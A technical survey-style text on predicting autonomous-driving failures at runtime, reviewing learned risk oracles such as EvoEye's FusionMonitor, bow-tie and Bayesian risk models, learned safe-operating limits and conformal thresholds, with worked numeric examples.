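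*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) used a label that doesn't require crashes. In about 150,000 short recordings of people driving in Switzerland, it labelled a moment hazardous if the driving network's steering or speed would differ from the human driver's by more than a set limit at any time in the next two seconds. This label produces plenty of failures, but many of these differences would be harmless.

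Hecker and his co-authors also divided their recordings into three equal parts, one to train the driving network, one to train the failure predictor and one to test both. A driving network makes unrealistically few errors on its own training data, so a predictor trained on those errors would learn an inaccurate pattern of failures. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* instead trained RiskMonitor on the same nuScenes recordings as the planners it monitored, so RiskMonitor may have had fewer and less typical failures to learn from than the planners would produce on new roads.

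Even when there are enough failures, safe moments vastly outnumber them, so an oracle can achieve a low average loss by giving everything a low score. RiskMonitor addresses this in two ways. First, it splits the safe moments into groups, trains a separate copy of the oracle on each group together with all the collisions, and averages the copies' scores. With 800 colliding plans, 9,200 safe ones and four groups, each copy would learn from 800 colliding and 2,300 safe plans, so collisions would make up 26% of its examples instead of 8%.

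The second is the focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the oracle assigned to the correct answer. A safe moment with a score of 0.1 keeps 1% of its loss, while one with 0.9 keeps 81%, so training concentrates on the moments the oracle gets wrong. Both methods make the scores even less suitable as probabilities, because they change the mix of examples or the weight of mistakes.

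More detailed labels can also help. Liang and colleagues trained their oracle to predict the kind of failure as well: a collision with a moving road user, a collision with a fixed object, or a rule violation such as running a red light. This raised the AUROC on DriveTransformer from 0.793 to 0.833, although the alarm used only the general risk score.

### Failures unlike the training examples

An oracle trained on one set of crashes may miss a crash that looks different. Strickland and colleagues saw signs of this in 2017. They measured the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. It was above 0.6 on scenes like those in training, but the best result they report on scenes unlike those was only a little above 0.35.

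Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, found a much steeper drop with real crash videos. They tested a classifier trained on labelled dashcam recordings, using the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ with equal weight:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The classifier scored 65.3% on 200 videos from the same collection, but only 25.2% on 200 videos from another crash dataset. A similar classifier's score for an indoor robot fell from 78.8% to 22.4% when the robot moved to a different building.

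For comparison, the researchers also gave the videos to a general-purpose model that processes images and text, without training it on crashes. Its score rose from 54.1% on the first dataset to 69.6% on the second, so the second set of videos was probably not inherently harder. When they gave the same model a list of recurring kinds of crash, such as rear-end collisions and unsafe cut-ins, it scored 71.4% and 77.9% on the two datasets. Recorded failures can therefore help an oracle without tying it so closely to the look of one dataset. However, people were driving all of these cars. F1 also depends on the threshold, so some of the classifier's drop could come from a threshold that no longer suited the new videos. An AUROC would have shown whether it did.

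Oracles trained in simulation seem to work better on new roads when the failures are of a kind included in their training. Liang and colleagues tested their trained oracles on 220 new routes without retraining them or changing the thresholds. The oracles warned of 69% to 72% of the failures, with false positive rates between 2.7% and 6.4%. On 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark, they warned of 50% to 68%. The categories of failure were the same as in training. A harder test would leave one category out of training, such as collisions with pedestrians, and check how many of those collisions the oracle could still predict.

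### How EvoEye's oracle works

EvoEye, which Cheng and colleagues described in July 2026, combines an oracle called FusionMonitor with a search for situations that the oracle gets wrong. FusionMonitor monitors Apollo by reading the messages between Apollo's modules.

At each frame, four small networks encode the four kinds of message. Two of them encode obstacle data from Apollo: the perception module supplies each detected obstacle's position, heading and speed, and the prediction module supplies its forecast path. The number of obstacles varies, so each of these two networks processes them one at a time, and attention pooling combines the results into a list of fixed length. Attention pooling is a weighted average with learned weights, so one car cutting in can count for more than ten keeping their distance. The other two networks encode the planned path and the control commands (steering,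 throttle and braking).

Another network merges the four results into one description of the frame. The oracle then combines the descriptions of the latest ten frames, which cover about half a second, to capture how the situation is changing. A final classifier turns the result into a risk score between 0 and 1. The paper describes the network that combines the frames as ordinary in one place and as recurrent, with a memory, in another, so anyone rebuilding the oracle should check the code.

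The simulator records the exact time of each collision, and each frame is labelled from that time using the three-second rule described earlier. Training minimises the cross-entropy. The oracle is tiny by current standards, with about 35,000 learned parameters. It takes 6.26 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor, well within Apollo's control cycle of 50 to 100 milliseconds.

### The tests on Apollo

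Cheng and colleagues ran Apollo in two traffic scenarios in the CARLA simulator. In the motorway scenario, six other vehicles overtook, cut in and braked suddenly. In the intersection scenario, Apollo had to cross without a protected green light while five other vehicles turned, crossed or merged. The researchers randomly varied 20 settings on the motorway and 10 at the intersection, such as the other vehicles' speeds and starting times.

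| Scenario | Set | Drives | Drives with a collision | Frames | Frames up to 3 s before a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Training | 107 | 33 | 63,191 | 1,947 (3.1%) |
| Motorway | Test | 100 | 25 | 55,147 | 1,475 (2.7%) |
| Intersection | Training | 177 | 110 | 54,094 | 6,490 (12.0%) |
| Intersection | Test | 177 | 92 | 62,382 | 5,428 (8.7%) |

The next table gives the results per frame at a target false positive rate of 5%. The lead times are averages over the collisions that each oracle detected. Detection required three flagged frames in a row. The paper's text gives no average lead time for responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS).

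| Oracle | Motorway: recall | Precision | Lead time | Intersection: recall | Precision | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 23.1% | 12.9% | 1.22 s | 21.6% | 32.5% | 1.31 s |
| RSS | 31.8% | 15.9% | – | 26.9% | 37.0% | – |
| SelfOracle | 30.6% | 16.0% | 1.10 s | 52.5% | 49.6% | 1.67 s |
| FusionMonitor | 47.0% | 20.4% | 2.31 s | 76.3% | 56.3% | 2.48 s |

FusionMonitor had the highest recall, precision and AUROC in both scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.872 on the motorway and 0.965 at the intersection, compared with 0.782 and 0.903 for SelfOracle.

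FusionMonitor's precision was much higher at the intersection than on the motorway, mostly because a larger share of the intersection frames came before a collision. If that share had been 2.7%, as on the motorway, the same recall and false positive rate would have given a precision of about 27% instead of 56.3%.

The lead times, which look good for a three-second horizon, exclude the collisions that an oracle missed. Cheng and colleagues also report that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, FusionMonitor detected 33.3% of the motorway collisions, on average 2.03 seconds ahead, and 82.6% of the intersection collisions, on average 2.07 seconds ahead. Counting each missed collision as a lead time of zero lowers the averages to about 0.7 and 1.7 seconds.

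When a single flagged frame was enough, SelfOracle had the higher detection rate on the motorway (97.3% against 81.3%), but this means little because random flags would have done almost as well, as calculated earlier. FusionMonitor was clearly ahead when detection required ten flagged frames in a row. Between these extremes, the gap could be small. With three frames in a row and a false positive rate of 1%, FusionMonitor led on the motorway by 4.0 percentage points, or one collision.

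Because there are so few collisions, the motorway results also vary by chance from one training run to the next. Cheng and colleagues trained FusionMonitor three times, and its recall at the 5% setting had a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points. At the 1% setting, recall averaged 17.6%, with a standard deviation of 9.0 points.

### How much did the collisions contribute?

FusionMonitor's higher scores could come from its training or its inputs, since both differ from SelfOracle's. SelfOracle received only camera images, while FusionMonitor received the positions and forecast paths of the other vehicles.

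A version of FusionMonitor that used only Apollo's perception module allows a closer comparison with time-to-collision and RSS, which relied on the same module's estimates of other vehicles' positions and speeds. At the 5% setting, its F1 score on the motorway was 25.7%, compared with 16.5% for time-to-collision and 21.2% for RSS. At the intersection, it scored 63.2%, compared with 25.9% and 31.2%. Training on collisions seems to have helped a great deal at the intersection and only modestly on the motorway, although this version's use of ten frames of history may also have contributed.

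Cheng and colleagues tested each of the other modules alone too:

| Modules used | Motorway: F1 at 1% | F1 at 5% | AUROC | Intersection: F1 at 1% | F1 at 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 26.1% | 25.7% | 0.826 | 64.8% | 63.2% | 0.957 |
| Prediction | 26.6% | 26.9% | 0.786 | 66.0% | 63.4% | 0.960 |
| Planning | 6.0% | 19.2% | 0.842 | 36.3% | 52.0% | 0.937 |
| Control | 4.3% | 11.5% | 0.797 | 33.7% | 51.3% | 0.932 |
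| All four | 22.2% | 28.4% | 0.872 | 64.1% | 64.8% | 0.965 |

The full oracle had the highest AUROC and the highest F1 score at the 5% setting in both scenarios. At the 1% setting, the versions that used only perception or only prediction scored slightly higher. None of these differences is large compared with the variation between training runs, so a developer could leave out planning and control with little loss in performance.

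Including past frames also helped less than one might expect. With a single frame instead of ten, the AUROC was 0.844 on the motorway and 0.950 at the intersection. Using 20 frames made the motorway results worse.

An oracle given only the control commands reached an AUROC of 0.932 at the intersection, which seems suspiciously high without any information about the other vehicles. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the commands may reflect a poor response to danger. The oracle may instead be recognising when the car is crossing, which could be enough to score well because all of the test drives used the same kind of intersection and more than half ended in a collision.

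Suppose that every drive contained one three-second crossing, and that every collision came at the end of one. An oracle that gave all crossing frames the same high score, whether or not a collision followed, would flag every frame before a collision and about 9% of the safe frames, giving an AUROC of 0.955. Flagging crossing frames at random until the false positive rate reached 5% would give a recall of 56%, slightly better than SelfOracle's 52.5%. A longer crossing would lower these figures, so they are only a rough guide. FusionMonitor's recall of 76.3% suggests that it can do more than recognise a crossing. To find out how much more, researchers would have to look only at crossing frames and compare those from safe drives with those from drives that ended in a collision. Cheng and colleagues don't report this comparison.

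### Searching for the oracle's mistakes

Running Apollo in a simulator is slow, and many runs teach the oracle little because it already scores them correctly. The second part of EvoEye, BlindSpotEvolver, therefore looks for scenarios in which the oracle's scores are wrong. It measures the error on a drive $x$ with $n$ frames as the average difference between score and label:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |s_i - y_i|$$

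Take an invented motorway drive of 600 frames, or about 30 seconds, that ends in a collision. The last 60 frames have the label 1. Suppose the oracle gives a score of 0.1 to each of the first 540 frames and 0.4 to each of the last 60. The errors are 0.1 and 0.6, so

$$f(x) = \frac{540 \times 0.1 + 60 \times 0.6}{600} = \frac{54 + 36}{600} = 0.15$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the oracle has missed this collision completely. Yet a safe drive on which it scored every frame 0.2, and never raised an alarm, would have a larger average error of 0.20, because safe frames far outnumber unsafe ones even in a drive that ends in a crash. Averaging the errors on safe and unsafe frames separately, then taking the mean of the two, would give the missed collision an error of 0.35 and rank it above the safe drive.

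To create a new scenario, BlindSpotEvolver picks an earlier one at random. It then either makes a local change, keeping the new scenario close to the old one, or draws a completely new scenario from the whole range of settings. The choice depends on the average error $\mu$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$ among the scenarios already tried nearby, and on how many of these there are. With $m$ such scenarios, including the chosen one, the value of searching locally is

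$$V = \frac{\mu + 2\sigma}{2}\left(1 - \frac{m-1}{m-1+\kappa}\right)$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant that controls how quickly a well-explored area loses value. The probability of a local change is $0.15 + 0.70V$, so it always lies between 15% and 85%. Large errors make a local change more likely, and so do errors that vary a lot between similar scenarios, because the oracle's scores may stop being reliable somewhere between them.

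If the drive in the example has no neighbours, $\mu$ is 0.15, $\sigma$ is 0 and $m$ is 1, so $V$ is 0.075 and the probability of a local change is about 20%. In the other 80% of cases, the search is the same as random sampling.

Most scenarios would have no neighbours at the start if neighbours must be close in all 20 motorway settings. Cheng and colleagues set the size of a neighbourhood to 20% of each setting's range, and two random values of one setting are that close 36% of the time. The chance that two random scenarios are that close in all 20 settings is $0.36^{20}$, or about one in 750 million. The terms for variation and crowding would therefore matter only after local changes had created some neighbours.

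After every ten new drives, BlindSpotEvolver retrains the oracle on all the drives collected and recalculates their errors. The experiments used five such rounds, which added 50 drives to the original 107 or 177. Stocco and Tonella had to guess which alarms were false when they retrained SelfOracle, but here the simulator supplies the correct label for every frame. All retraining happens before deployment, and the oracle in the car then stays fixed.

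### What retraining changed

Cheng and colleagues compared their search with choosing the 50 extra drives at random and with choosing them using AVFuzzer. AVFuzzer is an existing tool that searches for scenarios in which the driving system crashes, whether or not the oracle already predicts the crash. They also looked separately at "hard" drives. These are test drives with a collision that the original oracle failed to detect at the 1% setting with three flagged frames in a row. The table shows F1 scores at the 5% setting.

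| Extra training drives | Motorway: all drives | Hard drives | Intersection: all drives | Hard drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 36.5% | 64.8% | 49.9% |
| Random | 31.3% | 40.7% | 63.8% | 55.6% |
| AVFuzzer | 28.6% | 42.4% | 64.6% | 59.0% |
| BlindSpotEvolver | 32.7% | 52.1% | 64.9% | 62.0% |

On the full intersection test set, retraining with BlindSpotEvolver raised the F1 score by only 0.1 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues point out that the original oracle was already strong there. On the motorway, the score rose by 4.3 points with BlindSpotEvolver and by 2.9 with random drives alone. At the 1% setting, random drives brought an increase from 22.2% to 27.1%, almost matching the search's 27.5%. Such a small gap is roughly what one would expect if most of the search's new scenarios were themselves random draws.

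Searching for crashes was no better than random sampling on the full motorway set. This fits the argument that an oracle learns little from crashes it already predicts, but the scores vary too much to be conclusive.

The gains on the hard drives are more impressive, but they are exaggerated by how the researchers chose these drives. The original oracle had missed every one of these collisions by definition, so almost any other version would be likely to do better on them. Comparing the retrained oracles with each other is fairer. On the motorway, BlindSpotEvolver's 52.1% was still well ahead of AVFuzzer's 42.4%, but at the intersection the difference was three points. The hard sets were small, with roughly 17 collisions on the motorway and 16 at the intersection.

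The same effect should make the retrained oracle look worse on the collisions that the original detected, and the recall figures suggest it did. Recall rose from 25.3% to 39.8% on the hard motorway drives, but only from 47.0% to 53.9% over all the motorway collisions. If every collision contributed about the same number of frames, recall on the remaining third of the collisions must have fallen from about 90% to about 82%.

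Cheng and colleagues illustrate the benefit of retraining with a collision on a motorway. The original oracle raised no alarm beforehand, but the retrained oracle raised one about four seconds before the collision. Under the three-second rule, the first second of that alarm counts as false.

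## Can risk be calculated from a description of the driving situation?

EvoEye's oracle does not explain its alarms, and its scores are far too high to use as probabilities on a real road. Engineers can instead describe the steps that would lead to an accident and assign a probability to each. An oracle based on this description then recalculates the risk whenever the weather, the traffic or the condition of the car's components changes.

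### Bow-tie diagrams

Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, start from a bow-tie diagram, which safety engineers have long used to discuss hazards before a system goes into service. The knot of the bow tie is a hazardous event, at which control is slipping but nobody has come to harm yet. Threats on the left can lead to this event, and the event can lead to the consequences on the right. Barriers along the paths may stop an accident from developing. The example is a car in the CARLA simulator:

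| Part of the diagram | In the example |
|---|---|
| Threats | A pedestrian crosses the road, or another vehicle is in the car's path |
| Barrier before the hazardous event | The driving network slows the car in time |
| Hazardous event | The car approaches an obstruction at an unsafe speed |
| Barrier after the hazardous event | Emergency braking, which relies on radar |
| Consequence | A collision |

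ReSonAte adds numbers that depend on the current state $s$, which consists of the component failures present, the environmental conditions and the outputs of the car's monitors. One monitor scores how unfamiliar the camera image is, as SelfOracle does. ReSonAte treats an unfamiliar image as evidence that the driving network is less likely to slow the car in time, rather than as an alarm in itself.

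If event $e_1$ leads to event $e_2$ unless one of the barriers $b_1, \dots, b_n$ holds, the rate of $e_2$ is

$$R(e_2 \mid s) = R(e_1 \mid s)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - P(b_i \mid s)\bigr)$$

where $R$ is the expected number of events in a fixed period and $P(b_i \mid s)$ is the probability that barrier $b_i$ works. The formula assumes that, in a given state, the success of one barrier doesn't depend on the success of another. Where several threats lead to the same hazardous event, their contributions add up.

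In an invented example with one threat and two barriers, a car comes up behind a slow or stopped vehicle six times an hour.

| | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network fails to slow the car | 1% | 10% |
| Emergency braking fails | 5% | 30% |
| Collisions per hour | 6 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.003 | 6 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.18 |

The car would crash once every 333 hours in clear weather and once every 5.5 hours in heavy rain, so the risk is 60 times higher in the rain. If the radar also fails in the rain, emergency braking never works, and the car would crash about once every 1.7 hours.

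Hartsell and colleagues calculate the probability of at least one collision in a time $t$ as $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the collision rate. In heavy rain with a working radar, the formula gives a 0.3% probability for the next minute.

That figure describes the danger of driving in such conditions. It doesn't depend on whether a lorry is braking ahead, because the state in the example contains weather, sensor faults and monitor outputs but not the positions of nearby road users. ReSonAte could prompt a car to slow down or stop for a storm, but it could not give three seconds' warning that a particular vehicle will cut in, which EvoEye's oracle is meant to do.

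### Where the probabilities come from

To estimate how well a barrier works, Hartsell and colleagues simulate only the threat that it should stop. Suppose that $n$ runs have a certain condition, such as a blurred left camera, and the hazardous event occurs in $k$ of them. The estimate is

$$P(b \mid s_i = a) = 1 - \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

If the event occurs in 6 of 40 runs, the barrier's estimated success probability is 1 − 7/42, or 83%. If it occurs in none, the estimate is 98%, not 100%, because 40 successful runs don't prove that the barrier never fails.

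Hartsell and colleagues used 300 runs to estimate how well the driving network copes with vehicles in its path. This probability depends on seven signals: a blur detector and a blockage detector for each of three cameras, and the unfamiliarity score. There were far too few runs to test every combination, so the researchers estimated the effect of each signal separately and combined the results. With $k$ signals that are independent of each other, both overall and among the runs in which the barrier works, the combined probability is

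$$P(b \mid s_1, \dots, s_k) = \frac{\prod_{j=1}^{k} P(b \mid s_j)}{P(b)^{k-1}}$$

(The paper's signals run from 0 to $m$, and its printed exponent, $m-1$, is one too low by its own derivation.) This shortcut saves a lot of simulation, but it can produce impossible results. If a barrier works 80% of the time overall, and 90% of the time under each of three favourable conditions, the formula gives $0.9^3/0.8^2$, or 114%. When this happens, the independence assumptions cannot all be true, so anyone using the formula should check for results above 100%.

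### The test in CARLA

For validation, Hartsell and colleagues ran the car through 46 scenes with random amounts of cloud, rain and standing water. They also brightened images and blurred or blocked cameras. They compared the average collision rate ReSonAte estimated during each one-minute run with the actual number of collisions, for a total of 608 outcomes.

ReSonAte's estimated collisions and the observed collisions rose together. When it estimated at most one collision a minute, the fitted line was closer to the ideal of one observed collision per estimated collision. Above that rate, its estimates tended to be too high.

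The researchers also compared ReSonAte with a constant rate of 0.829 collisions a minute, the average over all the runs. They calculated the probability of the observed collision counts under each method. The logarithm of this probability was −709.8 for ReSonAte and −740.7 for the constant rate. The paper calls the difference, 30.9, a likelihood ratio, but it is the logarithm of one. The full set of results was about 26 trillion times more probable under ReSonAte than under the constant rate, which averages to about 5% more probable for each of the 608 outcomes. The estimates therefore contain information about risk, but not much about any single run.

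The constant rate was based on the true average, which nobody would know in advance. It was still a weak baseline, because almost any method that reacted to rain would probably beat it. The test also wasn't fully independent of the estimation, because a few of the 46 scenes were used to help set the probabilities.

A car that crashes every 72 seconds is also far from roadworthy. If a barrier never failed in 300 runs, its estimated failure probability would be 1/302, or 0.33%, even if the true probability were one in a million. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling rarely produces accidents in a more refined system, and suggest directing the simulations towards such accidents. They report no recall, false positive rate or lead time.

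The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs raised the time for each step from 24 to 217 milliseconds.

### Is a 10% risk really 10%?

An oracle is calibrated if its risk scores match how often failures follow. Of the moments to which it gives a risk of 10%, about one in ten should end in failure:

$$P(\text{failure} \mid s = p) = p$$

where $s$ is the risk score, and the equation has to hold for every value $p$ that the oracle gives. The prediction horizon has to be part of the claim, because a 10% risk over the next three seconds is much more alarming than a 10% risk over the next hour.

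To test calibration, researchers group moments with similar scores and compare the scores with the share of failures in each group. Take two invented oracles and the same 2,000 moments:

| Moments | Failures that followed | Score from oracle A | Score from oracle B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 1% | 20% |
| 800 | 80 (10%) | 10% | 60% |
| 200 | 100 (50%) | 50% | 95% |

Oracle A is calibrated and oracle B is not. B's scores add up to 870 expected failures, but only 190 occurred. Both oracles have an AUROC of 0.84 because they rank the moments identically, and AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration matters when someone uses the scores as probabilities. For example, a car that stops whenever the risk exceeds 15% would never drive with oracle B.

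An oracle can also be calibrated but useless. If it gave each of these moments a score of 9.5%, the overall share of failures, it would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5. Hartsell and colleagues' constant rate had the same problem. It matched the average number of collisions exactly but couldn't be used to tell dangerous runs from safe ones.

Bad calibration is often easy to correct. On a separate set of recordings, a developer can measure how often failures follow a score of 60% and replace that score with the measured share. ReSonAte's overestimates above one collision a minute could probably be corrected this way. The correction works only while driving conditions stay similar, and it can hide large errors among moments with the same score. If half of the moments with a score of 10% occur in rain, where 18% end in failure, and the other half occur in sunshine, where 2% do,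 the oracle passes the calibration test even though its score is much too low for rain.

Small risks are the hardest to check. With 800 independent moments and a true risk of 10%, the measured failure rate will usually be between 8% and 12%. With a true risk of one in 10,000, it takes about a million independent moments to collect 100 failures and measure the risk to within about 20% of its true value. If each moment lasts three seconds, that is about 833 hours of driving in that risk group alone. Some statistical guarantees avoid this problem because they don't require calibrated probabilities.

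### Bayesian networks

The paths in ReSonAte's diagrams cannot branch or join, except at the hazardous event. Hartsell and colleagues accept that this rules out more complicated interactions between causes, which a Bayesian network allows. A Bayesian network consists of variables joined by arrows, which usually run from cause to effect and never form a loop. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables with arrows into it. When the oracle observes some of the variables, it updates the probabilities of the others by Bayes' rule.

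Rain, for instance, can have arrows to both the driving network and the emergency brake. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that such shared causes make backup components less effective, and therefore insists on modelling the dependence. ReSonAte takes care of it when the weather is known, because every probability depends on the state. It does less well when the weather is uncertain. Suppose that, in the example above, heavy rain and clear weather are equally likely. The correct collision rate is the average of 0.003 and 0.18, or 0.092 an hour. ReSonAte's general formula averages the two barriers separately, which gives 6 × 0.055 × 0.175, or 0.058 an hour. That is 37% too low, because it ignores the fact that both barriers tend to fail together in the rain. (The CARLA experiment avoided this problem by assuming that the environmental conditions were known.)

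Reich and Trapp (2020), in *SINADRA*, proposed Bayesian networks that imitate how people judge risk on the road. They argued that engineers normally approve a car's behaviour using worst-case assumptions about its surroundings, so the car drives too cautiously whenever the situation is better than that. A follow-up by Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021), *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*, explains that SINADRA predicts what other road users will do from knowledge of what causes their behaviour, as well as from their movements, the usual basis for such predictions.

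An invented example shows why this could help. A bus has stopped at the side of the road, and in 2% of such cases somebody is about to cross from behind it. The bus doors are open in 90% of those cases and in 20% of the others. If the car's camera detects open doors, the probability that somebody is about to cross becomes

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.018}{0.214} \approx 8.4\%$$

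The risk has quadrupled before anyone has come into view, which time-to-collision could not have shown. If the camera can't detect the doors, the estimate stays at 2%.

The evidence for SINADRA is limited. Reich and Trapp's four-page paper outlines a process for building and checking the networks, and its abstract mentions no experiment. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) describes later work that added a way to build the prediction networks with machine learning. It also notes that any such method has to choose which features of the situation to observe, predict how they will change under certain assumptions, and rate the risk of the result. An error in any of these steps would affect the final probability.

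Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) offer a more recent proposal in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. Their example is a self-parking car that must not hit a pedestrian while moving. They start with a hazard, such as failing to detect an object, and trace its causes with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an event down into combinations of simpler ones. They link these causes to measurable conditions such as rain, fog, lighting and speed. A Bayesian network then combines the current conditions with uncertainty about the detection network and its training data to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly and measure how uncertain that estimate is.

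### Learning the limits of safe operation

Engineers can also leave the probabilities aside and identify the system's operational design domain, the set of conditions under which it should operate safely. Developers usually write it down in advance, but they often don't know which conditions a neural network can handle. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) learn these conditions from simulated successes and failures.

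They demonstrated the method on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line using a camera on the wing. They ran 500 simulations, varying the time of day, clouds, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. The aircraft had to be within 2.5 metres of the centreline by the ten-second mark and stay there.

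They then cut the simulations into short segments and labelled each one safe if, after a prediction horizon of five time steps, the aircraft met the requirement in at least eight of the next ten. They used these segments to train a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the conditions. They gave missed failures more weight than false alarms, and left out the camera images and the network's own output so that the oracle would not rely on the component it was checking.

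The first tree raised most of its alarms between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, when the aircraft's own shadow was interfering with the network. It raised far fewer on cloudy afternoons. The aircraft still left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. Skid marks were not among the tree's inputs, so it could not have learned to predict this. When Torfah and colleagues added them as an input, the new tree raised an alarm after ten time steps on the marks, and a stand-in for a human pilot steered back to the centre. They illustrate these results with example runs but do not give recall or false positive rates.

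The group's later work on cars adds a loop that learns from counterexamples. A bachelor's thesis by Cluitmans (2025), *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, describes this loop and tests a version of it. The loop first simulates the driving system, labels the recordings and trains a decision tree. It then runs new simulations with the tree in place and collects the tree's mistakes, both missed failures and false alarms. It adds these counterexamples to the training data and repeats the process. EvoEye's scenario search has a similar purpose, but also uses the oracle's errors to choose which scenarios to run next.

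Cluitmans used three simulated scenarios in which a moving car had to avoid a parked one. The tree received the distance to the parked car from two points on the bumper, how fast each distance was changing, and the steering angle. It had to predict a collision one second ahead, and the car braked when it raised an alarm. Each of the 50 cycles added 2,000 new recordings. In the simplest scenario, the cars crashed exactly when they were in the same lane, and the tree's inputs included whether they were, so it prevented every collision. In a harder one, collisions fell to almost zero after about 20 cycles. In the hardest, the car had to pull out from behind the parked one. There were few collisions, but in some cycles the tree had learned little more than to stop the car, raising an alarm in nearly every run.

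The thesis also shows why false alarms are hard to collect as counterexamples. Once an alarm makes the car brake, a false alarm and a prevented crash look the same in the recording, because neither ends in a collision. Cluitmans could not rerun the same drive without the oracle, and so measured how often the oracle raised an alarm, not how often the alarm was wrong.

Another drawback of a strict boundary is that it ignores how likely failure is. Under the definition Cluitmans uses, a situation is outside the safe limits if even one possible continuation ends in failure, so an oracle would have to raise an alarm even if only one continuation in a thousand did. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) return to probabilities in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* and define risk as the chance of breaking a safety requirement within a given number of steps.

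Skurka and colleagues model the system and its surroundings as a hidden Markov model. At each step, the situation moves from one state to another with a certain probability, and the oracle receives only noisy observations of the state. A limited number of simulations can't determine these probabilities exactly, so they learn an interval for each. The oracle then reports the highest risk compatible with the intervals. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb, and the estimated chance of them stepping out in the next second is 5% to 20%. The oracle uses 20%. If more simulations narrow the range to 8% to 12%, it uses 12%.

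Skurka and colleagues prove that such an oracle never estimates a lower risk than an ideal oracle that knows the true probabilities, as long as those probabilities lie inside the intervals. Unlike the ideal oracle, it is deliberately uncalibrated and would fail a calibration test because it overestimates the risk, although the gap shrinks as the data grow. In the researchers' experiments, it was safer and more accurate than oracles that learned directly from the same amount of data without a model. The proof requires the right list of states and possible transitions, which engineers supply from their knowledge of, for example, the laws of motion.

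### What the description leaves out

Explicit models are attractive mainly because people can read them. If the estimated collision rate jumps from 0.18 to 0.6 an hour, an engineer can trace the jump to the failed radar. Reading the model can also expose mistakes. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance print rules that a decision tree learned from simulations of the parking car, and some of them look wrong. With the sun low, the rules classify the car as outside its safe limits when its headlights are brighter. At 60 km/h in moderate rain, with the sun higher, one rule classifies the car as outside the limits and another as inside. An engineer would notice these mistakes at once in the rules but could easily miss them in a neural network.

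Explicit models also use knowledge that recordings lack. For example, engineers don't have to record a crash before building in the fact that radar-based braking won't work without radar. EvoEye's oracle would have to learn this from collisions, and might never learn it if the radar worked in all its training drives.

However, the calculated risk leaves out any hazard that nobody has listed. ReSonAte's diagram for the CARLA car covers obstructions on the road, so the car could drift into a ditch while the estimate stayed low. The skid marks on the runway were a similar omission, which the researchers discovered only because the simulator happened to include them. Dario and colleagues point out that developers often use learned models because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. The list of hazards is therefore likely to be incomplete in the situations where an oracle is most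 needed.

More testing can reduce the number of omissions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using counterexamples to correct both the system and the model's assumptions, and setting alarm thresholds by testing around known failure modes. That seems sensible, but it depends on the tests producing the missing hazard.

A model that assumes failures are independent can greatly underestimate risk, even if it lists every hazard. In the rain example, the driving network fails 10% of the time and emergency braking fails 30% of the time, so both fail in 3% of encounters if the failures are independent. But if spray from the vehicle ahead causes every network failure and blinds the radar at the same time, both fail in 10% of encounters. The true collision rate is then 0.6 an hour instead of 0.18. Adding spray to the state fixes this, but only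 if someone thinks of it and the car can detect it.

The calculation also depends on an accurate description. Ferreira and colleagues note in their survey that traditional safety monitors often rely on the output of perception being correct. If the rain sensor on the car in the example fails and registers clear weather during a downpour, the oracle will calculate 0.003 collisions an hour, one sixtieth of the true rate. Inputs that don't depend on the driving network, such as the time of day or a separate rain sensor, reduce this problem for slowly changing conditions, but they don't help when perception misses a road user.

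## Can an oracle guarantee how many failures it misses?

Conformal prediction lets developers limit the share of failures an oracle misses, even if its risk scores can't be read as probabilities. It uses recordings of past failures to set the alarm threshold, unlike SelfOracle, whose gamma threshold is set to limit false alarms. Developers don't need a full list of hazards, but future failures must statistically resemble past ones.

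### A threshold from past failures

Each recorded failure first needs a single score. One choice is the highest risk score between three seconds and one second before the crash, so that an alarm in the last second is too late to count. For aircraft, *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) similarly counts a warning less than 0.25 seconds before failure as a miss.

Sort the scores of the $n$ past failures from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)} \leq s_{(2)} \leq \dots \leq s_{(n)}$. If $e$ is the miss rate the developer will accept, the rule is

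$$k = \lfloor e(n+1) \rfloor, \qquad \text{raise the alarm if } s \geq s_{(k)}$$

where the brackets mean the whole part of the number.

The guarantee requires the new failure to be exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that all possible orders of these $n+1$ failures are equally likely. Independent failures under the same conditions meet this requirement, but a crash in the first snow of winter after 19 summer crashes does not, because it could only have come last.

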